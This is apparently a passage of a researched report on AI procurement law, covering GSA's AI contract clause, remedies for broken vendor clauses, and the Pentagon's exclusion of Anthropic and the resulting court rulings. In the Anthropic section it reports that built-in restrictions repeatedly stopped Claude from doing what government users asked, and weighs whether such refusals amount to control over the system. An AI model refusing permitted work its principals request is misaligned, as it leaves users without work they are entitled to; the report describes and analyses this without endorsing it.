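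Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, saw a "David and Goliath problem" in GSA's draft clause. A company selling a document tool built on Claude might supply little more than an interface, yet it would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance (Tillipman 2026, *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*). The company would also have risked claims under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and rewards whistleblowers. Tillipman nonetheless accepted GSA's reason for trying, which is that a clause is ineffective if it binds only the visible vendor while most of the risk lies with the companies behind it.

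The March draft gave agencies the most control on paper, because the prime contractor would be in breach wherever in the supply chain a failure occurred, but the developer made no promise to the agencies.

In June, GSA wrote four supplementary clauses for the prime contractor to pass on, one each for developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers. It based these roles on the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company with two roles would take on two sets of duties. Unless the contract set another date, the prime contractor had 120 days from starting work to tell the agency which companies filled the roles.

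An agency would therefore have learned who was in its supply chain, and each company that accepted the terms would have had duties suited to its work. But GSA replaced the prime contractor's responsibility for its suppliers' compliance with a duty of "due diligence in selecting and overseeing" them. The prime contractor could meet that duty by passing the terms on to its suppliers or by obtaining a signed attestation from each one. If an attestation turned out to be false, a prime contractor that had accepted it in good faith could argue that it had met its duty.

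GSA dropped the four roles from the final text. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the prime contractor must now pass the terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. The definition of a subcontractor includes suppliers to other subcontractors, however many contracts separate them from the prime contractor, but it covers only companies that process, transmit or handle government data themselves. The Defense Department's older cyber clause also binds companies further down the supply chain that handle sensitive information.

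Whether the terms apply to a developer depends on where its model runs. If the platform in the example sends the agency's case files to the developer's computers, the developer handles government data and the terms should apply to it. If the platform runs the model itself and the developer never sees the files, the terms apply to the platform but probably not to the developer. Anthropic is in a similar position with Claude Gov because it cannot see the Defense Department's prompts.

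This is a reasonable way to protect data, because a developer that never receives the files cannot leak them. It works less well for the other kinds of control. The developer may be the only company that knows about a fault in training or a plan to retire the model, and the clause would not require it to tell anyone. An agency that buys through such a platform has the most to gain from a direct undertaking by the developer.

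The final clause also requires the prime contractor to use "best efforts" in vetting its AI subcontractors. Will presents this as more demanding than the "due diligence" in the June draft, which may be right because the phrase suggests real exertion. But Wiley Rein describes the duty as best efforts *to conduct* due diligence, and a prime contractor could argue that it complied by asking the right questions, even if the developer refused to answer. An agency can prevent this argument by listing in its order the documents that the prime contractor must obtain before work starts.

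| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Prime contractor's duty towards them | Responsibility for their compliance | Due diligence in choosing and overseeing them | Best efforts at due diligence |
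| Main gain for the agency | One company answerable for every failure | A list of the companies in each role, with duties to match | Terms that follow the data through any number of contracts |
| Main gap | No promise from the developer | A false attestation might excuse the prime contractor | Developers that never handle the data may owe nothing |

### Industry's objections

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of them about control over suppliers. The Coalition argued that the largest developers offer standard terms that customers cannot negotiate and don't sign attestations for individual contracts. The draft also required 30 days' notice before a material change to the model, but a prime contractor might learn of the change only when the developer published its release notes. *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, makes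 the same complaint about the March draft and extends it to training data and model design, which prime contractors typically cannot see.

The Coalition wanted to let contractors rely on published security certificates, and to excuse them if a developer refused to cooperate despite their reasonable efforts. Certificates are useful evidence about data security, but they don't show whether a model wrongly rejects benefit claims. The excuse would remove the prime contractor's liability when the agency has the least information.

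The Coalition's other suggestion is better for both sides. It proposed that GSA itself negotiate government terms with the leading developers and give contractors a list of the developers that had accepted those terms. GSA already negotiates prices directly with developers, as its agreement with Anthropic shows. It can also offer them access to the whole federal market, while a small reseller has almost no chance of changing a developer's terms.

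Small companies had a separate complaint about cost. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, said its typical member has fewer than ten developers and no in-house lawyer. ACT cited the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification programme as a guide to the burden. The department estimated that a small company would spend about $6,000 a year to assess itself at the lowest level, and more than $100,000 over three years for an outside assessment at the next. These figures make it plausible that some small companies would stop bidding, though they don't measure the cost of GSA's clause. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and a lighter burden on small businesses.

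Open models presented a different problem, because a prime contractor has nobody to pass the terms to. Open-source programmers publish their work "as is" and usually have no dealings with the people who download it. PSC called the flowdown unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", in a comment that Will quotes.

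Palantir objected as a seller of platforms that run other companies' models. It said that holding such a platform to standards for models it doesn't control was "fundamentally flawed and irrational," as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the proposal.

Nvidia's and Palantir's objections are each reasonable, but if GSA had accepted both in full, no company would have been responsible for how a model behaves. The developer would have been exempt because it never received government data, and the platform vendor because it had not made the model. The agency would have carried the risk, although it knows less about the model than either company.

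GSA responded mainly by redrafting the clause. It adopted Nvidia's principle for flowdown and narrowed the reporting duty to material violations. It also exempted fully open models, but not open-weight ones, from the flowdown of foreign-control requirements. The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, so Palantir got only part of what it wanted. A GSA spokesperson said the changes would "reduce duplicative compliance burdens" and make the clause more commercially workable.

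Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw many improvements but warned that some terms could still keep companies out of the public sector market.

### Contracts as a substitute for law

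Some scholars object to using contracts for this purpose at all. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it lacks the public deliberation, accountability and permanence of a statute. Unlike a statute, which can bind every developer, a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and they can renegotiate it in private.

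Tillipman's main example is the agreement that OpenAI announced with the Pentagon in February 2026, hours after the department moved to exclude Anthropic. OpenAI's employees and users objected, and by 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted on social media new wording about domestic surveillance. The new wording may have been an improvement, but Congress and the courts had no part in it. The full agreement was not public, so outsiders could not tell how the new wording fitted with the rest.

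Privity also excludes the people an AI system affects. A claimant who is wrongly refused a benefit is not a party to the agency's contract and normally cannot enforce its clauses on audits or accuracy. The Houston teachers relied on their constitutional right to a fair procedure, since they had no contract with SAS. Because contract clauses give control to the agency, the public benefits only if the agency uses that control well.

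Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buying power will rein in the largest technology companies. In a statement published by the university, he called that hope "fanciful". He argues in *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* that weak regulation makes procurement a gatekeeper, "a role it cannot effectively carry out". Officials have to turn principles such as fairness into precise contract terms while negotiating with companies that understand the technology far better.

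In *Privatised border regulation, AI, MigTech and public procurement*, Sanchez-Graells also warns that regulation by contract exposes the public sector to regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them. The history of GSA's clause lends this some support, because GSA narrowed the prime contractor's responsibility for its suppliers after industry comments. But companies also lobby legislatures, and GSA at least published two drafts and held a public listening session.

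Sanchez-Graells's criticism of the EU's model clauses is easier to check. He points out in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that the light version contains no default terms on corrective action, quality management, or compliance and audit. He expects most public purchases of AI to use this version. A city that starts from it without reading the high-risk version may not notice that its contract lacks an audit right.

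The best case for using contracts anyway begins with timing, since an agency that buys a system now needs terms now. The EU's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, and in March Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) described a "regulatory vacuum" in the United States. Legislation would not remove the need for contract terms, because the AI Act's incident reports go to a regulator, not the buyer, and a general law is unlikely to specify which prompts and test results an agency may take to its next vendor.

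Standard clauses also help the agencies with the least expertise. Tillipman herself calls this the strongest defence of GSA's March draft. Most agencies lack the capacity to negotiate lighter, more tailored terms, so a strong baseline may be the only way to protect them. She would rather build up their capacity, which would be better in the long run but takes years, while a default clause protects an agency from the day it signs.

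A large buyer can sometimes change a whole market. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star energy-efficiency standard, and the label soon became common across the computer market. According to a review of Sanchez-Graells's work in the law journal Jotwell, Britain has also had some success in using procurement to protect the environment. AI is a harder case because a meter can measure a computer's electricity use, but no comparable test shows that a model treats claimants fairly.

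The two sides disagree less about the clauses themselves. Tillipman would keep contract terms on testing, data use, portability, incident reporting and changes to the model. Her objection is strongest where a contract decides what the state may do to people who had no part in the negotiations, such as whether it may use AI for surveillance or lethal force. Those decisions belong in legislation. Terms on inspection, notice and exit depend on the details of each purchase, so they fit well in a contract if the buyer can obtain them.

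### What buyers obtain

There is little evidence on what buyers actually obtain, and much of it predates language models. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) reports a test by two American law professors, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, of what local governments knew about their own systems. They filed 42 public records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs, including tools for policing, bail decisions and child welfare. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about how its designers had developed it.

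Brauneis and Goodman identified three causes: nobody had created adequate records, governments had not insisted on disclosure when they made their agreements, and vendors claimed trade secrecy. Because an agency can hold a document and still refuse to release it, their results show what the public could learn, and only indirectly what the contracts contained. Still, many replies suggested that the agencies had never obtained the information.

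Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed nearly 20 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that cities often acquire AI without a conventional procurement process. A department may accept a free trial, make a purchase too small to require competitive bids, or find that an existing vendor has added AI to a product it already uses. The sample is too small to show much about how common each route is. But when a city acquires AI without negotiating a new contract, it has no occasion to add better clauses.

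Federal agencies have more expertise but face a related difficulty. Tillipman (2026) compares the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that the more serious failure is that the government can't secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys AI through commercial channels. The paper is a legal analysis of a few prominent agreements, so it doesn't show how many federal contracts lack such rights.

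Local governments have tried to improve their position with vendors by sharing contract terms. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José started in 2023, publishes a model vendor agreement and an "AI FactSheet" on which vendors describe their system's training data, purpose and test results. A vendor can fill in the same form once for many cities, and a city without an AI specialist at least knows what to ask. Hundreds of agencies have joined, but membership figures don't show how many vendors signed the model agreement unchanged. A study of signed contracts would be much better evidence.

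### A defence ministry and a small town

The Pentagon has more bargaining power than almost any other buyer. Axios calls it the federal government's biggest technology customer and says its contract requirements can become de facto rules elsewhere. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, so $1 million of legal work would add only 0.5% to the maximum price. The department also has experts to test models and several developers competing for its business.

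Even so, the department could not get Anthropic to drop its limits on how Claude is used, and it had come to depend on the model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic tried to withdraw the model, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until there was a replacement. Most defence ministries have no such powers over an American developer, and their budgets are too small to make up for that.

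A small town, by contrast, could spend more on negotiating a contract than on a year's subscription. Suppose it buys a writing assistant for 40 employees at $30 a month each, or $14,400 a year. Thirty hours of work by an outside lawyer at $500 an hour would cost $15,000. Negotiating could also cost the vendor more than the town will pay. Both sides therefore have good reason to use the standard terms, even if those terms are bad for the town.

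If 100 such towns negotiate together, they represent $1.44 million of business a year, and the same legal work costs each of them $150. A state government can do this for them by negotiating one contract that its towns may use. American towns may also benefit from GSA's bargaining power, because federal law lets state and local governments order information technology from the Federal Supply Schedule. GSA's March draft defined "Government" broadly enough to include them. A town should check that its order contains the final AI clause and that the clause protects the town's data as well as federal data.

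A town's bargaining power also depends on the size of the vendor. A town that is a minor customer for a frontier developer may be an important one for a start-up with five clients, and the start-up might agree to an audit or to deposit its own source code to win the order. A town that cannot change the terms can still choose a monthly subscription over a three-year one and keep its own copies of its records.

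## What a public buyer can do when a clause is broken

A vendor can agree to an audit right or an exit plan and then fail to honour it. The benefits agency can respond in several ways, from withholding the next payment to excluding the vendor from future contracts. The fastest responses mostly put pressure on the vendor, while the slowest mostly get the agency money. Few directly give the agency the logs, data or running model it was promised.

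The times in this table are typical of US federal and English contracts, and the parties can change many of them.

| Remedy | What the buyer must show | Time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold payment | The work does not meet the contract | The next invoice | Puts pressure on the vendor |
| Suspend use | Nothing, under the final GSA clause | Minutes or hours | Stops the harm, and usually the service too |
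| Notice to cure | A specific breach | Often ten days or more | Restores control if the vendor complies |
| Terminate for convenience | Nothing, if the contract allows it | Days to give notice, months to move | Ends the relationship at the buyer's expense |
| Terminate for cause | A serious default | Usually after a cure period | Ends the relationship and supports a claim for costs |
| Damages | A breach, a loss and a link between them | Months to ten years | Pays for some of the loss |
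| Court order to perform | A breach that money would not put right | Days for an urgent order, much longer for a final one | Restores control if the vendor is able to comply |
| Exclusion from future work | Serious misconduct, repeated failure or a security risk | Usually weeks or months | Protects later purchases |

### Withholding payment and suspending use

Under FAR 52.212-4, the standard terms for US federal commercial purchases, an agency can reject work that does not meet the contract, have the vendor redo it at no extra charge, or seek a lower price. It does not need a court's permission. Agencies normally pay a proper invoice within 30 days, and an agency that withholds too much of the payment owes interest and may be in breach itself.

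The loss from a broken control clause is hard to value in money. Suppose the vendor charges $50,000 a month and runs the system well but refuses to hand over its logs. The agency could hardly justify withholding the whole fee, because it has had a month's service. If the contract makes 20% of the fee payable only when the logs arrive, the agency can hold back $10,000 a month without proving a loss.

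English courts are fairly tolerant of such terms. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided that a sum due on breach is an unenforceable penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. American courts usually ask whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss. An agency that needs logs to answer appeals should be able to defend 20% under either test, especially if it writes down its reasons when it sets the figure.

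Withholding payment works badly when the prime contractor is not the company at fault. A consultancy that loses $10,000 a month still cannot produce the developer's logs. If the consultancy then falls behind on its own bills, the developer may cut off access to the model.

Suspension is faster, but it gives the agency control only over what the system does, not over records or weights the vendor holds. An agency that pays a fixed fee should also negotiate a right to stop paying when the vendor's breach causes the suspension. Otherwise the delay hurts the agency more than the vendor.

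### Notice to cure and termination

A cure notice identifies the breach and gives the vendor a deadline for fixing it. The traditional American default clause for supplies and services allows at least ten days. Federal regulations have long advised contracting officers to send a cure notice before terminating a commercial contract for anything other than late delivery. Under the British Model Services Contract, the supplier similarly submits a rectification plan for the buyer's approval.

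GSA's June draft required the government to notify a vendor accused of breaking the rules on unbiased output and, as Crowell & Moring explain, to give it enough information to understand the finding and respond. This is fair to a vendor that cannot see the government's tests. But the information could reveal the test questions, so an agency should withhold some test cases and use them to check the repair.

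The contract should set different cure periods for different breaches, because ten days is enough time to hand over a log file but may be too short to correct a model's errors. It should also define what counts as a cure. If a model wrongly refuses claims, for example, the vendor should have to pass the agency's test again, not just report that it has installed a fix.

If the vendor doesn't fix the breach, the agency can terminate for cause. Under the American commercial terms, any failure to comply with the contract can be grounds for termination, but the agency has to justify its decision if the vendor appeals. If the agency turns out to be wrong, it is treated as having terminated for convenience and owes the usual payments for that, but not the profit the vendor expected from the rest of the contract.

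English law gives a buyer less protection if it terminates without sufficient grounds. A buyer has no general right to terminate for convenience unless the contract grants one. Without an express right to terminate, it can normally end the contract only if the vendor breaks an essential term or deprives it of substantially the whole benefit of the deal (the test from the 1962 *Hongkong Fir* case). Refusing one audit while the system works well may not meet that test, and a buyer that terminates anyway may have to pay the vendor's lost profits. An English contract should therefore state that the buyer can terminate if the vendor refuses an audit, conceals an incident or ignores an order to stop.

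Termination restores control only if the agency has another way to get the service. An agency that terminates for cause can usually charge the old vendor the extra cost of a replacement. If the old contract had a year left at $600,000 and the cheapest suitable replacement costs $750,000, the agency can claim $150,000. It will have to pay the new vendor long before it receives that money.

### Damages and liability caps

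To recover damages, an agency has to prove that the vendor broke the contract and that the breach caused the agency to lose money. Damages therefore suit a failed delivery better than a loss of control. If a vendor refuses an inspection of a system that turns out to work correctly, the agency may have lost nothing that a court can value in money. If the system makes wrong decisions, claimants may lose a great deal, but the agency has not suffered those losses itself.

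Suppose a fault affected 49,000 decisions and staff must recheck them all, so the agency does have a measurable loss. At ten minutes per decision and $40 an hour, rechecking costs about $327,000. The vendor may still dispute the claim. Under the standard American commercial terms, a contractor is not liable for consequential damages from defects in work the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Consequential damages are losses further removed from the defect, and lawyers can argue over whether rechecking counts. The contract can settle this by listing rechecking, corrected letters and temporary staff as direct losses.

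A federal agency has a procedural advantage because, under the Contract Disputes Act, its own contracting officer decides its claim first, and the agency can often deduct the sum from later payments. The vendor then has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. An English buyer that cannot deduct the sum has to sue for it.

A liability cap limits what the vendor pays even if the buyer proves everything. Under the GSA AI clause's 25% cap on decommissioning costs, the vendor pays at most $1 million on a $4 million order:

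0.25 × $4 million = $1 million

If the contract caps the vendor's share of decommissioning costs at $1 million and the shutdown costs $3 million, the agency must pay the other $2 million. The cap applies to decommissioning costs, so the agency may have a separate claim for other losses, subject to the rest of its contract.

The British terms can be more generous to the buyer. A common version of the Crown Commercial Service's Core Terms limits a supplier's total liability each year to the greater of £5 million or 150% of the estimated yearly charges. With charges of £4 million a year, the limit is £6 million, which would cover a shutdown that cost £3 million if other claims had not used it up.

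Vendors have good reason to want a cap on their liability, because a small company cannot insure against an unlimited claim and would either charge much more or refuse to bid. But once losses pass the cap, the vendor pays nothing for further harm under that clause. A buyer could accept a cap for honest mistakes but not for deliberate breaches, such as withholding the agency's data to force a renewal. A vendor can easily avoid deliberate breaches, so it has less reason to object to this exception.

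English law already removes a contract's cap on liability when the vendor commits fraud. Before signing a contract with the broadcaster BSkyB in 2000, the technology company EDS misrepresented how quickly it could deliver a customer service system. The contract capped liability at £30 million. In 2010 the High Court found that EDS had made the statement dishonestly, so the cap did not apply. EDS's new owner, Hewlett-Packard, settled for £318 million.

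### Indiana's dispute with IBM

Indiana's dispute with IBM over its welfare system shows how long a damages claim can take. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with the company to modernise how it decided applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. The new system relied on call centres and electronic documents instead of a caseworker for each family. Applicants complained of lost papers, long delays and wrongful refusals. In October 2009 the state announced it was ending the contract for cause, and each side sued the other in May 2010.

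The first judge decided in 2012 that IBM's failures were not serious enough to be a material breach, and awarded the company about $52 million. The Indiana Supreme Court found in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract, but upheld $49.5 million of the payments due to the company. In 2017 a second judge assessed the state's damages at about $128 million, which left the state owed about $78 million after deducting IBM's share. The Supreme Court largely upheld that award in June 2019.

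That was nearly ten years after the state ended the contract, and the net award was about 18% of the roughly $437 million it had paid IBM. Much of the delay came from the dispute over whether the breach was material. The judges had to weigh missed performance targets against what IBM had done well. A list of failures that automatically count as material would have narrowed that dispute.

Another clause did more to keep the service going, because it let Indiana take over IBM's agreements with its subcontractors. The fee for doing so made up $40 million of what the state owed IBM. Indiana could therefore keep people who knew the system while it built a replacement. A benefits agency could ask for the same right over its consultancy's contracts with the cloud host and developer, though the host and developer would have to agree to the transfer in advance.

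Indiana's system was not modern AI, and few contracts are as large or as bitterly disputed. A small claim might settle in months. But proving that a language model caused thousands of wrong decisions could be harder than counting missed calls, especially if the vendor controls the logs.

### Orders to perform

Of these remedies, only a court order directly compels the vendor to do what it promised. English courts can grant specific performance, an order to carry out the contract, if damages would be inadequate, but they are reluctant to order anyone to run a business.

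In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket chain closed a loss-making shop despite promising in its lease to keep it open. The House of Lords refused to order the chain to reopen it. Lord Hoffmann distinguished orders to carry on an activity, which can bring the parties back to court repeatedly, from orders to achieve a result, which a judge can check once. Under that distinction, an English buyer has a good chance of getting an order for the vendor to hand over a data export or release an escrow deposit, but a weaker case for an order to operate a model for six months.

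Courts have nevertheless made suppliers keep delivering essential goods for a time. During the oil shortage of 1973, an English judge stopped a company from cutting off a chain of petrol stations that could not find another supplier (*Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum*). An agency that depends on one model could argue that it has no alternative either, although the vendor would reply that competitors sell similar models. The agency would have to show how long switching would take, so its exit plan could become important evidence.

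A low liability cap can help a buyer obtain an urgent interim order. In *AB v CD* (2014), the owner of an online trading platform tried to end a company's licence to market it. The contract restricted the damages the licensee could recover. The Court of Appeal kept the licence in force until an arbitrator could decide the dispute, because a claimant may suffer a real loss that it cannot recover under the contract. English judges can make such orders within days. The buyer normally has to promise to compensate the vendor if the order proves unjustified.

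US federal agencies would find it much harder to get this kind of order. The boards of contract appeals and the Court of Federal Claims, which hear most disputes under federal contracts, can award money and declare what a contract means, but they generally do not order a contractor to perform. State and city buyers can go to ordinary courts, which apply rules closer to the English ones. In *Laclede Gas v Amoco Oil* (1975), a federal appeals court ordered an oil company to honour a long-term contract to supply a gas utility with propane.

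The vendor's duty to keep performing during a dispute partly makes up for this. The contracting officer can instruct the vendor to hand over the logs now and argue about the cost later. A vendor that refuses risks termination and a bad performance record, which is a more serious threat to a company that depends on federal work than to a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

The best preparation under either system is to turn general duties into single acts that a judge or contracting officer can check. A duty to "deliver the complete export within five days of a written request" is harder to dispute than a duty to "cooperate with the transition." Even so, an order won't help if the company cannot carry it out.

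### Penalties for false statements

The False Claims Act is the US government's main legal tool against contractors that lie to get paid. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government does not have to prove that the company intended to cheat. A whistleblower who brings a successful case usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers.

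Recent settlements have concerned cybersecurity promises similar to those vendors now make about AI. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. It had given itself a security score of 104 on the Defense Department's scale, which runs from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

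In May 2025 Raytheon, its parent company RTX and Nightwing, which had bought the business involved, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that an internal system used for defence work lacked required protections. Two months later Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over alleged weaknesses in its software. The Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Both cases were settled, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

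An AI vendor could face a similar case if it falsely certified that it did not train on government data, or reported test results it knew to be wrong. The Act can also reach companies that have no contract with the agency, because it covers anyone who causes another company to submit a false claim. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to a subcontractor that had supplied falsely marked radio tubes to a prime contractor. A developer that signs a false statement for a consultancy could be in the same position. The Act therefore strengthens the signed statements that vendors may use under the GSA AI clause, because a false one could expose the vendor to such a case.

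A false statement violates the False Claims Act only if it is material, meaning that it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that paying in full despite knowing of a violation is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that discovers a broken audit clause should therefore at least object in writing before it pays the next invoice. The Act deters false statements, but cases often take years, the money goes mostly to the Treasury, and the agency does not get its logs.

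### Exclusion from future work

The mildest form of exclusion is a poor performance report, which other federal agencies can read when they compare bids. Debarment bars a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. The grounds include fraud, a wilful failure to perform and a history of poor performance. The company normally receives notice of the reasons and 30 days to respond. An agency can suspend the company immediately during an investigation if the public interest requires it.

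In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 lets buyers exclude suppliers for serious breaches or persistent poor performance, and lets ministers place companies on a debarment list. These powers protect later buyers, but the current agency still has the faulty system, and debarring a company does not automatically end its existing contracts.

Debarring an AI developer may not stop a federal contractor, such as a consultancy, from using the developer's standard model. A regulation quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California generally bars contractors from giving a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but it exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products. The Defense Department used much broader powers against Anthropic, although Anthropic had not broken its contract.

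### Anthropic's two restrictions

The department's partners had always used Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human control. The department gave Anthropic a top secret security clearance while these limits applied. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the department demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

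The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, replied that a vendor should have no veto over military decisions. In January 2026 he had instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. Both sides had a serious argument, since a company knows its model's weaknesses best and an elected government has to answer for how it fights and gathers intelligence.

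On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the term. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the government can require companies to put defence orders first. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without. Anthropic refused, and offered to help the department move to another vendor.

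Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close".

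The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. The department instead invoked a rarely used law, which affected Anthropic's other customers much more. A partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract replaced Claude with another model for its work at the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

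### The August judgment

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate court cases, both filed on 9 March. Section 3252 of title 10, which Congress passed after the 2010 debate on foreign attacks on military computers, lets the department exclude a supplier from national security systems. Anthropic challenged its use in the federal district court in California. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers to agencies across the government and covers many more information systems. A company has 60 days to contest an exclusion under the 2018 Act by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

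Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures after 17 days and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism. Officials had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in their own statements, which was strong evidence of this. Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving the company no chance to answer the accusation before acting on it.

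The designation also failed under section 3252. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks and did not consider a supplier that openly insists on a contract term to be a saboteur. The department had also skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. It did not explain to Congress which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, rather than from the intelligence official named in the regulations.

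The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. It defeated one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Five agencies also defeated a narrower claim that they had imposed unauthorised sanctions, because the record did not show that they had gone beyond interim steps. Pausing a tool while officials decide what to do may therefore carry less legal risk than announcing a permanent ban, although those agencies still lost on the other constitutional claims.

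### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the government.

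The two courts were interpreting different words. Section 3252 requires an adversary, but the 2018 Act covers a risk from "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system in order to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive and can simply mean to control something skilfully. Katsas considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

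The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The judges also rejected the free speech claim. They found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

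Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read the listed verbs together, in light of the law's history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that is able and willing to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable is certain to be "manipulating" the product.

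Henderson's objection is hard to answer, because most commercial models refuse some requests and most software licences restrict use. At the hearing in May, Katsas suggested that the department would still have a concern without a kill switch, since "The model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). But every developer's models are unpredictable, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque systems. The government's lawyer in Washington emphasised trust more, citing the prospect of "new red lines". The majority's better argument is that judges are poorly placed to decide how much a military should depend on a supplier it distrusts.

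On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit put the government's appeal against the provisional order on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

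### What the rulings settle

Both courts accept that a public buyer may refuse to buy from a vendor that rejects one of its terms, and Anthropic never disputed this. So a city, like the Pentagon, can refuse to sign a contract that lacks a term it wants, such as an audit right.

The rulings differ on whether a federal buyer can do more. For now, the department can use the 2018 Act to keep Anthropic out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, without proving that the company intended harm. The D.C. Circuit is the only appeals court that hears these petitions, so its reading will also govern other agencies unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's judgment prevents the department from relying on section 3252 but leaves the separate exclusion under the 2018 Act in place. Neither ruling supports a ban on unrelated private business or gives such powers to states,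 cities or foreign governments.

Neither court decided whether the government can force a developer to supply a model on terms it has rejected. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The department wanted to use Claude without the two restrictions, but it removed Claude instead. Exclusion may have more effect on the next vendor, which now knows it could be excluded for refusing, but it may also persuade some companies to avoid defence work.

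It is also unclear whether the 2018 Act would help an agency whose vendor refuses an audit. Anthropic's restrictions limited what the government could do with the model, and the majority treated that as control over the system, but a vendor that only keeps its records secret does not obviously "manipulate" anything. The agency would do better to withhold part of the fee and send a cure notice.

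## Whether the clauses work when the vendor has lost control

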